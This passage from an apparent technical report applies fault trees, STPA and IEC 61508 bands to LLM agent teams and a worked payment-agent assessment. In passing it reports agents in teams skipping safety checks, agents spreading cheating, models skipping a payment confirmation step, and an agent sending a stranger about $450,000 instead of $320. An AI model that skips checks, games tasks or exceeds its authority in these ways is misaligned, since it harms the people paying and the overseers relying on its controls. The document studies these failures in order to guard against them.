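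In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because meeting the 95 percent target meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a team with a project manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part of the program.

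With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with two other models. On a second task, recommending news while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

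Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice missed patients and to try to fix the problem. In the sepsis task, accounting for these three behaviours statistically reduced the single agent's advantage from an average of 24 points across the models to 4.

This evidence is only suggestive. An LLM labelled the behaviours after seeing each run's final result, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All five models came from Anthropic.

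Every programmer in such a team can complete the assigned part correctly while the finished program misses patients. Nobody has to break a rule for this to happen, unlike the cheating that spread between agents in Vaid's experiments. In STPA's terms, no controller is responsible for the safety constraint. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the project manager write a safety specification. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably solve the problem, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety issues.

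These results also make fault tree calculations less reliable when they use figures from testing each agent separately. If an agent checks the whole result when working alone but not when working in a team, its failure probability from single-agent tests does not apply to the team. The company would have to measure that probability with the other agents present.

### Interaction hazards in a fault tree

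Leveson's criticism has a condition attached: fault trees are inadequate if they focus on component failure. They need not do so, and the payment agent's tree already has a new supplier and a forged invoice among its basic events. The double payment can be added as

invoice paid twice = d AND n AND v,

where d means that both agents receive the invoice, n that the second agent does not learn of the first payment in time, and v that an approver allows the second transfer. If the list of paid invoices updates overnight and the approval screen shows no earlier payments, n and v are almost certain whenever both copies arrive on the same day. If that happens with one invoice in 200, the company will pay about 15 of its 3,000 monthly invoices twice. A duplicate check in T would add a fourth event to the cut set.

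However, the program that generates the tree could not have found this cut set from the existing annotations, because it traces wrong outputs back to their causes and each of the two proposals is correct on its own. Somebody has to recognise the hazard before the program can find it.

STPA is designed to find accidents in which no component fails, but there is limited evidence that it does this better than other methods. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and many more, at lower cost. They support this by citing presentations at workshops devoted to STPA and its underlying theory. STPA also gives no probabilities, so it can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss but cannot show that one happens 15 times a month and another once in ten years.

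The company should therefore start with STPA, before writing annotations. The hazards STPA identifies become top events, and its scenarios supply basic events and missing connections. The fault tree program can then combine these with ordinary failures, and tests can provide probability intervals for events with stable probabilities. Some events have no stable probability, such as a model disregarding evidence in an untested situation. For these, the company can enforce the safety constraint with ordinary software outside the agent, as Doshi and colleagues propose, and test that software.

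After a change, the company can regenerate the tree quickly, but repeating STPA takes people's time. A new document reader with the same connections requires only new annotations and tests. A second agent or a new tool changes who controls what, so the analysts should repeat STPA. Replacing the LLM doesn't change the control structure, but the results of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest that a new model may skip different checks when it works in a team. The company should therefore test the whole team again, even if the new model does better on its own.

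## Worked assessment of a payment agent

Suppose the company wants to give the payment agent 10,000 payments a year and will tolerate at most 10 transfers to a wrong account. That is a target of 0.001 per payment. The assessor uses the simpler design, in which C and H check every proposal and the hold never opens without H's answer. All the inputs are illustrative:

| Basic event | Symbol | Probability per payment or per check |
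|---|---|---|
| T changes the account number | t | 0.00001 |
| R misreads the invoice | r | 0.001 |
| M's record is wrong | m | 0.001 |
| P writes a wrong number from correct inputs | p | 0.002 to 0.02 |
| C misses a wrong proposal | c | 0.05 to 0.2 |
| H allows a wrong proposal that C has passed | h | 0.1 to 0.5 |

The first three are single values only to keep the arithmetic short. A real assessment would give them intervals too.

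P's range is plausible for current models, but public tests can't confirm it. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with simulated sellers and real cryptocurrency. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 made no payment or budget errors. By the 3/n rule, no errors in 80 tasks gives an upper bound of about 3.8 percent on a model's error rate, nearly twice P's upper end. The tasks also tested something different from P, since the most common failures were paying twice and paying more than the listed price.

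H's upper end is not a worst case either. The testers in Anthropic's coding study missed 86 percent of dangerous commands.

### The same components in three designs

For the design in which C and H use sources of their own, adding up the cut set probabilities (the rare-event approximation) gives

P(top) = t + (r + m + p) × c × h.

Lower end: 0.00001 + (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.002) × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00003

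Upper end: 0.00001 + (0.001 + 0.001 + 0.02) × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.00221

The approximation adds little error here, even though h can be as high as 0.5, because only the small probabilities r, m and p are added together, and c and h multiply their sum. The exact upper end is also 0.00221 to three significant figures.

Now suppose that P and C run on the same LLM, and that C misses 40 percent of P's errors for a shared reason (a beta factor of 0.4, applied to P's errors). C misses the other 60 percent with probability c, so

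P(top) = t + ((r + m) × c + p × (0.4 + 0.6c)) × h.

Lower end: 0.00001 + (0.002 × 0.05 + 0.002 × 0.43) × 0.1 = 0.00011

Upper end: 0.00001 + (0.002 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.52) × 0.5 = 0.00541

C's overall miss rate on P's errors is now 43 to 52 percent. The range of 5 to 20 percent applies only to the errors that C does not share with P. Testers would measure roughly that range if they gave C invented mistakes.

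In the third design, C and H also both take the supplier's account number from M. A wrong record then causes a wrong payment without any other failure, so m leaves the brackets:

P(top) = t + m + (r × c + p × (0.4 + 0.6c)) × h.

Lower end: 0.00001 + 0.001 + (0.001 × 0.05 + 0.002 × 0.43) × 0.1 = 0.00110

Upper end: 0.00001 + 0.001 + (0.001 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 0.52) × 0.5 = 0.00631

| Design | Probability per payment | Wrong payments a year |
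|---|---|---|
| Independent components | 0.00003 to 0.0022 | 0.3 to 22 |
| P and C share errors | 0.00011 to 0.0054 | 1 to 54 |
| P and C share errors, and C and H both use M | 0.0011 to 0.0063 | 11 to 63 |

The lower end rises about 37-fold from the first design to the third, although every component is as reliable as before. Most of the increase comes from M. A wrong record leads to 0.05 wrong payments a year when the checks are independent and at their best, but 10 a year when both checks rely on M. The upper end rises less than threefold because P's errors dominate it in every design. Calculating only the worst case would therefore hide much of the damage done by the shared record.

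Real approvers have failed in this way. Attackers stole about $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, which required several people to sign each transfer. Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes the chief executive as saying that all the signers saw a falsified interface with the correct address. Each signer had a separate hardware device as a second source, but according to an expert in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, they approved the transaction without checking its full details on that device.

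### Which change to make first

Fault tree programs rank basic events with measures such as the Fussell-Vesely importance, which Ansys' *Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* explains is the share of the top event's probability that comes from cut sets containing a given event. In the third design, at the lower end of the range, m accounts for 91 percent of the risk and P's errors account for 8 percent. At the upper end, m accounts for 16 percent and P's errors account for 82 percent. The most important component therefore depends on a number that the company doesn't know, so the assessor should compare specific changes across the whole range.

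The first candidate is to show H an account number from a source that does not depend on M, such as the signed contract. A wrong record then has to get past H:

P(top) = t + (m + r × c + p × (0.4 + 0.6c)) × h.

Lower end: 0.00001 + (0.001 + 0.00005 + 0.00086) × 0.1 = 0.00020

Upper end: 0.00001 + (0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.0104) × 0.5 = 0.00581

| Change to the third design | Wrong payments a year |
|---|---|
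| None | 11 to 63 |
| H sees an independent account number | 2 to 58 |
| C uses a different LLM, which removes all shared errors | 10 to 31 |
| C uses a different LLM, which reduces shared errors from 40 to 35 percent | 11 to 59 |
| H sees an independent account number, and no shared errors remain | 1 to 26 |

If a different LLM removed every shared error, it would prevent up to about 38 wrong payments a year, far more than the new screen could. But among Kohli's nine judges, errors were only about a tenth less correlated between model families than within them. A similar improvement here would reduce the shared errors from 40 to about 35 percent and prevent fewer than five wrong payments a year. The independent account number prevents at least five for every combination of inputs within the ranges, and nine if H misses only 10 percent of errors. The independent account number should come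 first and a different LLM for C second.

The new screen may also improve h, which the calculation leaves unchanged. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) reports an experiment in which people approved 55 percent of unsafe agent requests with a conventional prompt and 24 percent with the most informative display. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and arranging the same facts differently had no clear effect. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell, from 92 to 86 percent, so the company should expect more correct payments to wait.

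More tests come third because they narrow the range without preventing any wrong payments. Some tests would narrow it much more than others. After the screen change, the upper end is 58 wrong payments a year. If tests showed that P's error probability was at the lower end of its range, that figure would drop to 11. The same result for H would reduce it to 12, but for C only to 48. The company should therefore test P and H before it spends much on measuring C's ordinary miss rate. Testing C on P's real errors is more valuable, because it would replace the assumed 40 percent with a measurement.

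### Comparing the range with the target

If the upper end of the range is below the target, the design meets the target, provided the inputs and assumptions hold. If the lower end is above the target, the design misses it. If the target lies inside the range, the evidence is not enough to tell whether the design meets it.

The third design misses the target, since even the lower end of its range is 11 wrong payments a year. The company should not put it into service. After the screen change the range is 2 to 58, so the design may or may not meet the target.

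The assessor can work out what evidence would settle it. If tests supported upper bounds of 0.007 for p and 0.2 for h, and the other inputs stayed at their upper ends, the result would be

0.00001 + (0.001 + 0.0002 + 0.007 × 0.52) × 0.2 = 0.00098,

or just under 10 wrong payments a year. For p, the company would need about 430 different test invoices without an error, or about 680 with one error. For h, it would be enough if H missed no more than 5 of 50 seeded errors. Each bound has 95 percent confidence, so the company could be at least 90 percent confident that both hold. P may still fail the test. Even if its true error probability is 0.002, it has only a 42 percent chance of getting 430 invoices right in a row.

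In the meantime, the company can restrict the agent to payments that can wait for an independent check. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a batch of payments whose recipients may change after the payer has approved several alternatives. In their model, a trusted check of every payment before its deadline removes the risk, and only payments that cannot wait remain exposed. A phone call to the supplier could serve as this check if the clerk gets the number from somewhere other than the invoice.

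Zheng and colleagues also measure risk by the amount of money sent wrongly instead of the number of wrong payments. The company needs such a target as well, because 10 wrong payments could cost 500 euros or 5 million. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent that sent a stranger tokens worth about $450,000 by its operator's estimate, when the stranger had asked for about $320. That incident adds only one to a count of wrong payments. A limit on each transfer, enforced by T, would bound the loss without changing any probability in the tree.

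### The bands of IEC 61508

Assessors may also want to compare the result with the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) sets out the two scales of the current edition:

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand (low demand) | Dangerous failures per hour (high or continuous demand) |
|---|---|---|
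| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The agent makes 10,000 payments a year, so the assessor has to use the hourly scale. The third design's whole range, 0.0011 to 0.0063, lies within SIL 2 on the per-demand scale, but that scale is for functions that act no more than once a year, such as a home smoke alarm. The lowest rate for any of the three designs is 0.3 wrong payments a year, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour (0.3/8,760). This is more than three times the limit for SIL 1, which allows about one failure in 11 years.

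Demand is still high if the safety function is taken to be only the checking by C and H, which faces a demand only when a proposal is wrong. In the design with independent components, 40 to 220 proposals a year are wrong. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) calculates the hazard rate for a single layer of protection as the demand rate times the probability of failure on demand. Here that is 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 a year at the lower end and 220 × 0.1 = 22 a year at the upper end. Adding T's 0.1 a year gives the same totals as the tree.

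The comparison is only a benchmark, because a number alone is not enough to claim a SIL. Under IEC's draft third edition of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), developers must also meet all the standard's other requirements. The draft can be applied to economic loss, but it covers only two of three classes of AI software and sets additional requirements for the second. An assessor would first have to show that an LLM belongs to one of those two classes. Voting on IEC's 2026 text closed on 13 November, and the edition is still in development.

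### Why a straddling range supports only the worse band

Suppose a different company's agent does operate in low demand, and its probability of failure per demand is between 0.00003 and 0.0022. That range spans SIL 4, SIL 3 and SIL 2. It supports a claim to SIL 2 at most, because the evidence doesn't rule out a probability as high as 0.0022, which is in the SIL 2 band.

Picking the most likely value in the range does not solve this. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an assessor whose most likely value is 0.003, in the middle of SIL 2. The chance of failure on the next demand is the average of all the values the assessor considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. This average is usually higher than the most likely value, because the true value could be many times higher but can't be below zero. In their example with the widest uncertainty, the average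 is 0.01, on the border of SIL 1, even though the assessor is 67 percent sure that the system achieves SIL 2 or better.

They also asked 12 safety experts to judge a real design. Three gave it a very high failure probability. The other nine, as a group, were about 90 percent confident that it met SIL 2 or better, but their average failure probability was again 0.01. Assessors therefore have good reason for their usual habit of claiming one level below what the evidence suggests.

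For an assessor who can state only one bound and a degree of doubt, Bloomfield and colleagues derive a worst case. If the assessor has doubt x that the failure probability is below y, the probability of failure on the next demand is at most

x + y − xy.

An assessor who is 95 percent sure that a probability is below 0.0001 can therefore guarantee only that it is below about 0.05. To guarantee 0.001 from the same bound, the assessor would need to be 99.91 percent sure. The calculation is very cautious because it assumes that the system always fails if the bound is wrong. A company that can defend a less extreme assumption, such as an upper limit on how often P errs in any plausible case, will get a lower figure.

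### What an honest report contains

The range means little without the conditions under which the assessor obtained it. A usable report has at least the following:

- **The decision and its target.** The report states the tolerated number of wrong payments, the tolerated loss and the confidence required. The company should set these before anyone calculates the result. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat the confidence a decision needs and the confidence an argument provides as separate questions.
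- **The definition of failure.** Testers have to check each recipient and amount. In one task in *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, checking only the total paid out would have accepted an attempt that gave individual partners the wrong amounts.
- **Versions.** This means dated versions of each LLM, along with prompts, settings, tools and permissions. Tunctürk and colleagues listed two of their three models under names with no dated version, so a later test under the same name might use a different model.
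- **The request mix.** The report gives the shares of scanned letters, new suppliers and busy days, with their own intervals. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of one class vary from 5 to 35 percent instead of fixing it at 20, the width of their result grew from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points.
- **Assumptions about dependence.** The 40 percent belongs here, together with every source, model and prompt that two components share.
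- **Intervals and the evidence behind them.** The number of independent tests matters more than the number of runs. *APort Vault* (2026) reports no unauthorised payments in 69,297 runs behind an authorisation check. Treating every run as independent would give an upper bound of 0.0043 percent. The runs came from only 790 source sessions, so the paper quotes 0.38 percent, almost 90 times higher.
- **Exclusions.** The calculation omits forged invoices from invented suppliers. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one success per 2,000 invoices, they would add five wrong payments a year, half the whole allowance. It also omits bribed approvers and invoices paid twice to the right account.

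The assessment should list separately the assumption that no payment bypasses H. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) tested a payment workflow on 18 models and found that 10 sometimes skipped a confirmation step, with resulting gaps of 0.01 to 5.45 percent. If 5 percent of proposals never reached H, H's lower miss rate would rise from 10 to 14.5 percent. The payment agent avoids this only if T, rather than P's prompt, enforces the hold.

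### When to repeat the assessment

Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation whenever a model version, prompt or usage mix changes, and using the result to decide whether to release the new version. Different changes make different parts of the assessment obsolete:

| Change | What the company has to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tool, agent, permission or data connection | The search for hazards, the tree and any affected tests |
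| New LLM or prompt for P | Tests of P, then of C and H on P's new errors |
| New LLM or prompt for C | Tests of C on P's errors, then of H on what C passes |
| New approver or approval screen | Tests with seeded errors |
| Request mix outside the stated intervals | The weighting, and tests of any new class of request |
| Wrong payment by a route missing from the cut sets | The annotations and the tree |

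Results for one model may not hold for a new model from the same family. In the payment benchmark by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid again all nine times.

The company should also set an alarm on the number of wrong payments. If the true rate is 10 a year, the probability of four or more in one month is about 1 percent. A month like that is a reason to suspend the agent and look for a wrong input or a missing cause, even if nothing in the system has changed.

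### Signs of a bad assessment

A reader can find many faults in an assessment without redoing the calculation:

- It reports one number for a learned component, or a range for each component but only one number for the system.
- Its risk estimate falls steeply with every LLM added. Patel and colleagues' formula for independent agents gives five agents with a 5 percent error rate a joint error rate of 0.116 percent, which makes them look better than one agent with a 1 percent error rate.
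- It lists two checks but doesn't say where each gets the correct account number.
- It uses the share of requests that people approve as if it showed how many errors they catch.
- It gives a precise probability for something that attackers decide.
- It compares thousands of payments a year with the per-demand bands, or quotes the best band that the range touches.
- It has no exclusions, no expiry conditions and no result that would have led the company to say no.
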